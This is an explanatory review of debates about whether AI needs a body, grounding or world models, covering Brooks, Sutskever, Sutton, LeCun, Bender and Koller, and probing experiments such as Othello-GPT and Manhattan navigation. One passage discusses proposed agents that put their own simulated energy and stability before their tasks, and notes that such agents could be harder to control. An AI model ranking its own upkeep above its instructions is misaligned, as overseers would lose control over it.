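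Even a perfect predictor of text might be a poor guide to the world, because the process that produces text includes the writers. The murder in a detective novel is invented and the author chooses the culprit, so a network that predicts the culprit's name well has modelled the author at least as much as the crime. A good predictor must also model writers' errors. If half the people who write about goldfish repeat the myth that the fish have a three-second memory, a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by giving the myth a probability of about one half wherever the context doesn't show whether the writer is one of them.

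Sutskever accepted that pre-training alone doesn't produce a truthful assistant, and relied on later training to make it truthful. This can work if the network has already learned to tell well-informed writers from badly informed ones. When Patel asked whether imitation could ever surpass human performance, Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could work out what a far more capable person would do, even if no such person existed. But the predictor would have to extrapolate beyond its training data, where a shortcut is most likely to fail.

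Another difficulty is that people don't write everything down. Sutskever replied that text-only networks placed red closer to orange than to blue without ever having seen anything, because visual information "slowly leaks in through text". A person hears one or two billion words in a lifetime, while a network can read trillions, so it can learn from text what a person would have to learn by sight. He thought of text and vision as having an "exchange rate", and did not think any facts were impossible to learn from text.

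This reply works well for colour, which people mention constantly. They seldom describe how firmly to grip a wet glass, so learning that from text might take far more text than exists. Sutskever himself told Patel that training text would one day run out. Images and video help with much of what people don't write down, but they don't convey how the glass feels in the hand.

Sutskever was also less confident about reliability than about knowledge. Patel asked him why AI might turn out to have produced little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the reason would be reliability: people would still have to double-check every answer. This is very close to Brooks's conclusion that a language model needs a person in the loop, but Sutskever expected further research and training to remove that need.

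### How much people must build in

A network that learns from data still needs people to design it and choose the data. In March 2019, Brooks and the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued about how much of this human work is necessary.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes it. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building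 in their ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only general methods, chiefly search and learning, that can discover such things.

Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human contribution had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. The successful image-labelling networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Their designers had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Learning this from examples would have taken many times more computation. Brooks also mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. He argued that engineers who solve the problem by collecting and labelling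 more images are building in knowledge just as surely as if they had programmed it.

Brooks also complained about how much data and power AI needs. A person may need only a handful of examples to learn something that takes a network billions. Computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

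Sutton and Brooks disagreed partly about degree, since Sutton himself listed convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems still used. Language models have since provided evidence for Sutton's view on labelling, because the next word in ordinary text serves as the label and nobody has to annotate it. They also support his view on cost, at least for companies that can afford it. Quartz reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are spending tens of billions of dollars on scaling up language models. But Brooks was right that people would keep supplying structure. Sutskever said in 2025 that AI companies had whole teams creating new tasks for reinforcement learning.

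None of Brooks's objections in this exchange requires a system to have a body, since engineers can build in both colour constancy and convolution. People who think text is enough can't rely on Sutton for support either, because text records what people have already discovered, and he wanted machines that can "discover like we can". Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind later argued that AI should rely less on data from people and learn by interacting with its surroundings, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says world models are making progress*.

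### Intuitive physics from watching

Video gives a network a more direct record of a scene than text does, because text passes through a writer first. When Huang asked in 2023 whether a network could learn the physics of the world from videos, Sutskever simply answered yes. Two years later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that this seemed to be happening in Veo 3, the company's video generator.

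The podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Hassabis that Veo 3 challenged the idea that only a robot could come to understand the physical world. According to Fridman's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis replied that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. Neuroscientists had theories that perception depends on action. He was surprised that now "it seems like you can understand it through passive observation". The model's handling of liquids, materials and light impressed him most, partly because he had written physics engines for games and knew how hard such effects are to program.

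Hassabis compared the model's grasp of physics to a child's rather than to that of a physicist who can work through the equations. He called its ability to predict coherent frames "a form of understanding", but not a deep one. He also thought that a true world model was still some way off and that interactive videos would be a step towards it.

Hassabis based this on how the clips look. Veo 3 produced about eight seconds of consistent video, in which errors were hard to spot "at least at a glance". Most viewers are poor judges of how water should splash. A generator can also show a plausible splash without being able to predict where the water from a particular glass will go, and researchers need controlled tests to tell the two abilities apart. Still, if Hassabis is right that the model has even a child's grasp of physics, the claim that a system needs a body to learn any physics is wrong.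 Physical skill is separate, because a system could know that a falling glass will break and still be unable to catch it.

Hassabis has an interest in the answer, since his company makes Veo and, as The Decoder reports, he says building world models has always been DeepMind's plan for reaching human-level AI. His change of mind is some evidence for his new view, but that view also suits his company.

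### Doubts from within machine learning

The roboticist Sergey Levine doubts that language models learn about the world as people do. The title of his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Levine considers whether language models resemble human minds because they learned about the world in the same way or because they copied the results of human learning from what people have written. He calls the second process an "incredibly indirect" way of scanning human brains.

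Levine's main evidence is that video prediction has achieved less than text prediction. If predicting data were enough to learn how the world works, networks trained on video should have done at least as well as networks trained on text, because video shows the physical world more directly. He concludes that language models copied representations that people had formed through experience, without going through the learning process that formed them.

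In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he explained that text is easier because writers have already picked out what matters to people. A camera pointed out of a window records pedestrians, cars, water and clouds, and a network that tries to predict the whole scene could do an enormous amount of work modeling the clouds and never model the pedestrians. Most of the bits needed to encode a video describe details that nobody cares about. Bill Peebles, who worked on OpenAI's video generator, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, he argues that video contains less intelligence per bit but that there is vastly more of it. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, though The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* reports that many laboratories have made world models their next target.

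Other researchers use Plato's cave to argue almost the opposite. A team at MIT hypothesizes that very different networks are converging on similar representations because language and images are both shadows of one world, Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026. Convergence is some evidence for this, but it doesn't refute Levine. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so both kinds of data may also reflect what human minds find important.

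Levine's argument is weaker against the idea that language models have a world model than against the idea that they can build one themselves. A good copy of what people know about violins and bowling balls is still a model of them. Levine also told Patel that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, although people use that alphabet almost entirely to show how single words are pronounced. This goes beyond simple copying because the model has combined two things it learned separately.

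Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, develops AI for robots, so he has a commercial reason to stress what recorded data lacks. Yet its robots run on a network that began as one of Google's open models, and he says such models give robots common sense, such as knowing what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign. He thinks robots will learn more from video because they have a task to focus on, and compares them to someone who watches a year of sport knowing that they will have to play tennis.

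Sutskever himself doubts how well models generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview given after he had left OpenAI and co-founded SSI, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He contrasted this student with one who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career.

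People may see and move so well because evolution prepared them for it. Sutskever pointed out that this can't explain why they learn mathematics and programming from so little data, since their ancestors did neither. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, one that machines could also have. He no longer believed that scaling up 100 times would transform everything.

These doubts leave the mathematics of the 2023 argument intact, but weaken the assumption that real networks get close to the best compression. A network that had learned the rule for addition would add unfamiliar numbers correctly, while one that had learned patterns in the examples might not. Models that generalise poorly have probably not fully learned the process that produced their data. Sutskever's bug example may also be out of date, since even Brooks acknowledges that coding assistants have improved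 rapidly. As a remedy, Sutskever wanted better ways of learning rather than a body. These included a sense of how well one is doing before the final result is known, which a teenager learning to drive has from the start.

Both of his positions suited his employer at the time. In 2023 he was chief scientist of a company whose strategy relied on scaling. By 2025 he was at SSI, which had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and stood to gain if new ideas mattered more than computing power.

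## The position that models need grounding but not a body

Some critics of language models agree with Brooks that text alone doesn't connect a system to the world, but think something other than a body could. Their candidates include other people's intentions, human feedback, video and the results of the system's own actions.

### The octopus test

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across:

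M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define a relation M that contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window, but a collection of text contains only the words. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn the relation from any amount of text, because the text never includes the intents.

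In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever having seen the islands, learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk easily, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

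Bender and Koller used the story to make a claim about meaning and to predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But by 2023, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* noted, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. That paper therefore retells the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus is then in the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese Room, and nothing it writes can show whether it understands.

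*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) suggests that the prediction was poor because an octopus that overhears a single conversation has very little to learn from. If it had tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the web's text for 20 years, it might describe bears and sticks accurately, although it still couldn't act outside text. Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and responses. That is true of a predictor that only memorises, but one that has learned the rule for addition can do sums it has never seen.

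*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the octopus argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not under others. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the argument is strongest if representations can connect to the world only through causal or informational links. They might also connect through matching structure. For example, if a network places "red" closer to "orange" than to "green", its internal arrangement matches part of the arrangement of colours.

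Bender and Koller also imagined a system that is trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing linking the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought the task clearly unfair. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) calls this thought experiment misleading, because networks trained separately on text and images arrange their concepts in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from later work. This similarity makes it easy to learn which word goes with which image, but the mapping still has to come from somewhere. Text seems to provide much of the structure of concepts but not their link to images.

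The argument is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning from data that carry some trace of speakers' intents, such as photographs paired with text, or conversations marked as successful or not. They also allowed that program code might contain some grounding when it includes tests that state what a program should output. Developers now train models on images and reward them when their programs pass tests, so the argument no longer covers leading models.

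Bender and Koller differ from Brooks here, since none of these additions requires a body. Their evidence from child development is mostly about the role other people play in learning. They cite Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it, and toddlers who learned a word only when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were. But language models became fluent through passive exposure, so how children learn is a poor guide to what machines need.

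### Human feedback as a source of reference

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that people use "grounding" for five different connections:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and movement representations in the same system |
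| Relational | Other words |
| Communicative | What a conversation partner takes it to mean |
| Epistemic | Entries in a store of knowledge |

They think only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad's proposal fails for this reason. If a system links "horse" to a stored image of a horse, something still has to make the image about horses.

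In a thought experiment meant to separate the senses from reference, an implant records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking, but it would have learned from recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. Rich sensory data would therefore not be enough to give it reference.

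They draw two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. First, an internal state must carry information about something through a causal link to it, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information, which makes error possible. A neuron that evolved to detect edges makes an error if it fires when there is no edge, whereas smoke can't make an error about fire because it has no such function.

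A language model can meet the causal condition through other people's testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard of it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. The other condition is harder to meet, because pre-training gives a network only the function of predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback adds a suitable function. When raters rank answers partly by truthfulness, training rewards the model for matching the facts, so a false answer counts as a failure.

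On this view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, a sharper break with Brooks than Bender and Koller make. SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, is an example of the second point. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the robot's body did nothing to ground the model's words.

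The argument is weakest where it relies on human raters, who often judge an answer without checking it and may reward whatever sounds true to them. The model would then be trained to sound true, which is very close to Brooks's charge that it produces something that "sounds like an answer". Automatic tests avoid this problem where they exist. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models are reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can represent the world and often be wrong, as prey animals are when they flee from predators that aren't there.

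Other critics reject the whole approach. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same words can express different things on different occasions, that only the speaker's intentions determine which, and that language models have no such intentions. This is a serious objection for anyone who shares Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that an account of referential grounding is only one more description, and that "concepts about grounding are not grounding." But this objection would count against any description, including a description of digestion, which can correctly state what digestion requires without digesting anything.

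### What a mind without senses could know

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) examines the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address he gave in January 2023. He rejects the premise that genuine thought requires senses.

Chalmers asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. It might start with simple sums and eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that we should accept such a being as possible unless we find a reason not to. The weak forms of theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or action say that *some* thought depends on such things, which he finds plausible. Only the strong forms, which say that *all* thought does, would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds little evidence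 for them.

A pure thinker could think about itself, logic, causes and the mathematical structure of a possible world. If it could also exchange text with people, it could think about Barack Obama, because the name would reach it through a causal chain that began with Obama. But it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "walking", or know how to ride a bicycle. Its grasp of red would resemble that of Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

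The argument relies heavily on what we can conceive, and thought may depend on the senses in a way nobody has discovered. Chalmers acknowledges this, and does not claim that language models think. He also disagrees with Brooks less than it seems. Brooks denies that an ungrounded machine can understand *in the way people do*, and Chalmers agrees that it would lack part of what people understand about colour and movement.

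Studies of people born blind partly test how much language can convey. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to describe, so the disagreement was not due to a lack of words for it. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, facts that are a better guide to fur and feathers than to colour.

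Kim, Bedny and colleagues later tested understanding as well as facts in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants had learned the general principles of colour better than the colours of particular objects.

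A language model reads far more than any person hears, so it should do better on the particular facts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* recounts that GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, could produce good numerical codes for displaying colours on a computer screen after seeing a few colour names with their codes. Language does not supply the experience of red or the ability to pick out a red thing by looking. This gap matters a great deal for a machine that sorts fruit, but it may matter little for written work. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training had similar scores on standardised exams. The blind participants also had touch, hearing and bodies that move, so their results show that language can partly make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for all of them.

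### An argument for grounding alone

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue explicitly for this middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuous loop in an environment, which may be digital. Grounding gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things outside the symbols. Embodiment is presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, chosen because together they satisfy five established definitions of intelligence.

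| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it does not need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another | Goals can concern a digital environment |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text very well |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to see what its actions change | Software with consistent rules also responds to actions |
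| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent needs feedback on which states are better | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

Their example is a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its goal is to make a set amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or small programs, measure which brings the best return, and do more of that. A cooperative person transfers the money, verifies accounts and completes bot checks, but the agent must come up with all the ideas. Brooks could point out that this design keeps a person in the loop, although that person is there to run errands, not to catch mistakes.

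Ma and Narayanan don't name any result that would refute them, but some can be inferred from their argument. They hold that a program without interaction cannot generalise beyond its training. This would be refuted by a system that learned only from fixed text and could still work out the effects of unfamiliar interventions. There are theorems about how far such learning can go. Their claim that a body is unnecessary would be weakened if digital agents kept failing at some general ability that robots acquired. However, they have excluded the most likely example by saying that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire that intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. An engineer who agreed with Brooks could accept both concessions and continue building robots.

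A bigger problem is that their version of grounding requires so little. If the rules of chess are enough to ground a chess program, the requirement excludes few systems that anyone would call intelligent. They also say that their argument doesn't depend on whether text alone can ground meaning. If it can, every language model already has grounding, and researchers who favour scaling can accept the claim in the paper's title without changing their plans.

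Part of the disagreement with Brooks is about terminology. In his 1991 definition of embodiment, Brooks requires a body but also stresses that the system's actions immediately affect what it senses. Ma and Narayanan classify this feedback as interaction and argue that a system needs it to understand causes. The remaining disagreement is about whether this feedback must come from a physical world.

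### Learning from video or from experience

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is as critical of language models as Brooks is. In a talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and dismissed the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs learned world models, which he defines by what they predict:

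sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state of the world, aₜ is a possible action, and f predicts the state that would follow. A system can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best one. Since f predicts the effect of an intervention, it is a causal model as well as a world model.

LeCun would train such models on images, video, audio and scientific data. His systems would plan using a model, which puts him closer to the designers of Shakey than to Brooks, but they would learn the model instead of getting it from programmers. He also wants the model to be abstract, which could answer Levine's worry that a video predictor will waste capacity on details such as clouds.

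The main difficulty is supplying the action in the formula, because most video shows what happened without recording what anyone did to cause it or what would have happened otherwise. A system has to infer the actions or get them from another source. LeCun also said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with how much coding assistants have improved. He has a financial stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

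Sutton puts action first. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Silver argue that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards from the environment. They contrast this with human feedback, in which a rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. A person can read a cake recipe and say that it looks good, but someone has to bake and eat the cake to find out. Learning from consequences is also the best remedy for the weakness in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, because how the cake turns out doesn't depend on how convincing the recipe was.

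Sutton directly rejected Sutskever's case for text when he told Patel in September 2025 that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He is closer to Brooks than LeCun is, since Sutton and Brooks both want machines to learn or act through constant contact with their surroundings. But in Sutton's account, those surroundings can be a computer interface or a laboratory as well as a room. The best objection to his view is that experience is slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, while human data are plentiful. Developers already train models on text first and then let them learn from the results of their actions, so experience may add to human data without replacing them.

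### The biological case for a body

Neuroscientists have recently restated the case for a body. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is a lasting model of the system's own internal state, such as hunger, temperature and fatigue in animals. The researchers published their argument in *Neuron* in April 2026.

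Kadambi and colleagues' main example uses about a dozen dots placed on the joints of an otherwise invisible human figure. People immediately see a person, but an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure, but none of the models the researchers showed, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised it when it was rotated by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence that a model needs a body, because the later models improved without one. The researchers themselves expect more training and better designs to fix such failures.

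Their claim about safety is more original. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi argues that AI systems face no built-in consequences for their actions, whereas an animal's need to stay alive restrains what it does. The researchers propose testing models in simulations where an agent's energy and temperature vary and it has to rest or find food, even when this conflicts with its task. But an agent that puts its own stability before its instructions could be harder to control. The researchers also cite work in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked, so an agent's concern for its own state was not enough to make it help others.

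They also recommend something less than a full body. McNulty reports that they do not think AI has to copy human neurobiology, and a simulated energy level would be enough for some of their tests. Brooks required a system to get its knowledge through physical sensors, so a simulated energy level would not meet his standard, though a robot's battery gauge would.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people first learn how objects and other people behave by interacting with them, and then attach language to that knowledge. A child has handled fragile things before learning the word "fragile". Developers often do the reverse, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement.

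The paper describes five kinds of brain circuit that support such knowledge, which deal with navigation, possible actions, exploration, the regulation of the body, and telling the effects of one's own actions from other events. For example, grid cells help a rat keep track of its position by firing at regularly spaced points as it moves. Similar activity appears when people reason about abstract spaces, such as how competent and how popular some fictional characters are. This suggests that the brain reuses its navigation circuits for abstract thought. The brain also has partly separate circuits for actions such as reaching and climbing, which the paper compares to the behaviour-based robots that Brooks pioneered.

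Some of this evidence supports inherited structure more than learning through a body. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has navigated at all, and action then calibrates it. In an immobilised worm, researchers found patterns of brain activity that matched seven kinds of movement. Evolution presumably shaped these circuits in animals with bodies, but engineers might be able to build similar structure into a model. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which biological features are essential, and that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations. Unlike Brooks, they give world models a central place.

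The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum takes the idea of inherited structure furthest. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains are built from the start to model the world and choose actions, and that language later extends this ability. He contrasts mice, which learn to move and handle objects with no language and very little data, with language models, whose abilities are uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

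His alternative gives the language model a smaller role. In one experiment, his team described a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked people which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped the table. The language model only translated the description into a program. A simple physics simulator then worked out what would fall by running the program several times with slightly different arrangements of the blocks. Although the system had no body, its averaged results predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the answers of people who saw pictures of the blocks.

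However, the test measured agreement with human judgements rather than accuracy about the blocks. In each area where such models predict people well, scientists wrote at least part of the world model by hand, as Tenenbaum acknowledges. If Sutton's bitter lesson holds here, general learning will eventually outperform these partly handwritten models. Tenenbaum's team has begun to use language models to write the world models also, which may prevent this but relies on language models for some of the work he wanted to move out of them.

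His proposal resembles the modular design that Brooks recommended to Newsweek. But Tenenbaum's physics simulator has no sensors, and it is the kind of detailed internal model that Brooks's robots did without. It shows that a system that has had no contact with blocks can predict how they will fall, provided that someone who has had such contact writes the physics.

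## Do models trained on recordings have a model of the world?

Tenenbaum, whose simulator had handwritten physics, doubts that a network can acquire a world model just by learning to predict patterns in data. Brooks denied in 2023 that GPT models have one. Sutskever's argument about compression implies the opposite. Researchers can test these claims because they can record every number inside a running neural network and change any of them.

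### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes a token, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into the next. A probe is a second, much simpler model that estimates some fact from these activations. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum:

ŷ = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, often several thousand numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. For example, ŷ might be an estimate of a city's latitude, computed from the activations just after the network has read the city's name. Researchers choose w and b to fit some of the cities, then test the probe on the others. If its estimates are accurate for those too, the activations contain information about latitude.

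A good probe result can still be misleading. A more complicated probe may compute the fact from raw material that the network merely passes along, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also contain the information without it affecting the output. Similarly, a thermometer on a laptop's case would show how hard the processor is working, but cooling the case would not change the result of a calculation.

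To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers intervene on the network itself. They adjust its activations until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes in the way the new reading implies. If the information were only a by-product, the output would stay the same.

### A board that the network never saw

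The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

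In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, with each square represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. It never received any information about the rules, the board or which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games doesn't explain this result. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

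They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Finally, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe showed one disc as the other colour, which altered the set of legal moves. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games could not have helped with those boards, so the network must have been using its internal board to choose moves.

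One of the failures was caused by the probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same network did represent the board linearly, but it recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe can miss a world model because researchers have guessed its form wrongly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

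These results refute the general claim that learning to predict recorded symbols cannot produce a world model. They are weaker evidence about what Brooks was criticizing, because Othello has exact rules and a small board, and every list of moves is enough to reconstruct the position. Text about the world is incomplete and often wrong.

### Places and dates in a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of models Meta trained on ordinary text, internally represents where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and trained linear probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored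 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for schools, churches, bridges and other sites in New York City. Probes for dates scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

The geography might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stored only each place's country, a probe could learn the average position of every country and still produce a decent map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. They scored each estimate by the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to the right spot, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but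 at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model had its own map.

They also found single units whose activity tracked dates. When they fixed one of these units at different values, a smaller Llama-2 model changed the decade in which it placed a famous song, a film and a book. This is better evidence that the model used the date information, though it comes from a handful of examples.

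A language model with no physical experience of any place had learned roughly where things are. This counts against a literal reading of Brooks's charge that such models have only correlations between words. But locations and dates do not show how a situation will unfold. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured, but did not show, that the model's representations of space and time belong to a fuller causal model.

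### Routes through Manhattan

A better test is whether a network can use its map. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and calculated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

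All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were possible, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network produced the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why valid moves are weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 each, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A network that always predicted every legal move and no illegal ones would have recovered the rules exactly, but one whose predictions are nearly always legal may not be close to them.

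They therefore used two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. If two routes lead to different places, some sequence of turns must be possible from one but not the other, though the difference may appear only after many turns. A perfect network would score 1 on both tests.

| Training routes | Intersection read by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
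|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with imitation traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | About 100% |

The last column gives each network's success rate when the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns, chosen at random, with other possible turns. Replacing only 1% cut the first network's success rate from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so with 1% replaced, about two-thirds of trips would have no detour. By this rough estimate, the network hardly ever recovered from a single wrong turn.

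The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the third network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors could not account for this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

Yet the third network coped with detours, still reaching the destination by a valid route 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced with random ones. An odd-looking map is therefore a poor guide to how a network will perform. The other two networks probably failed because of what their recordings left out. For example, someone who always takes the shortest route rarely ends up in a side street facing the wrong way. More data may also have helped, since the third network had about 40 times as many tokens as the first. But the traffic network had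 14 times as many as the first and did no better.

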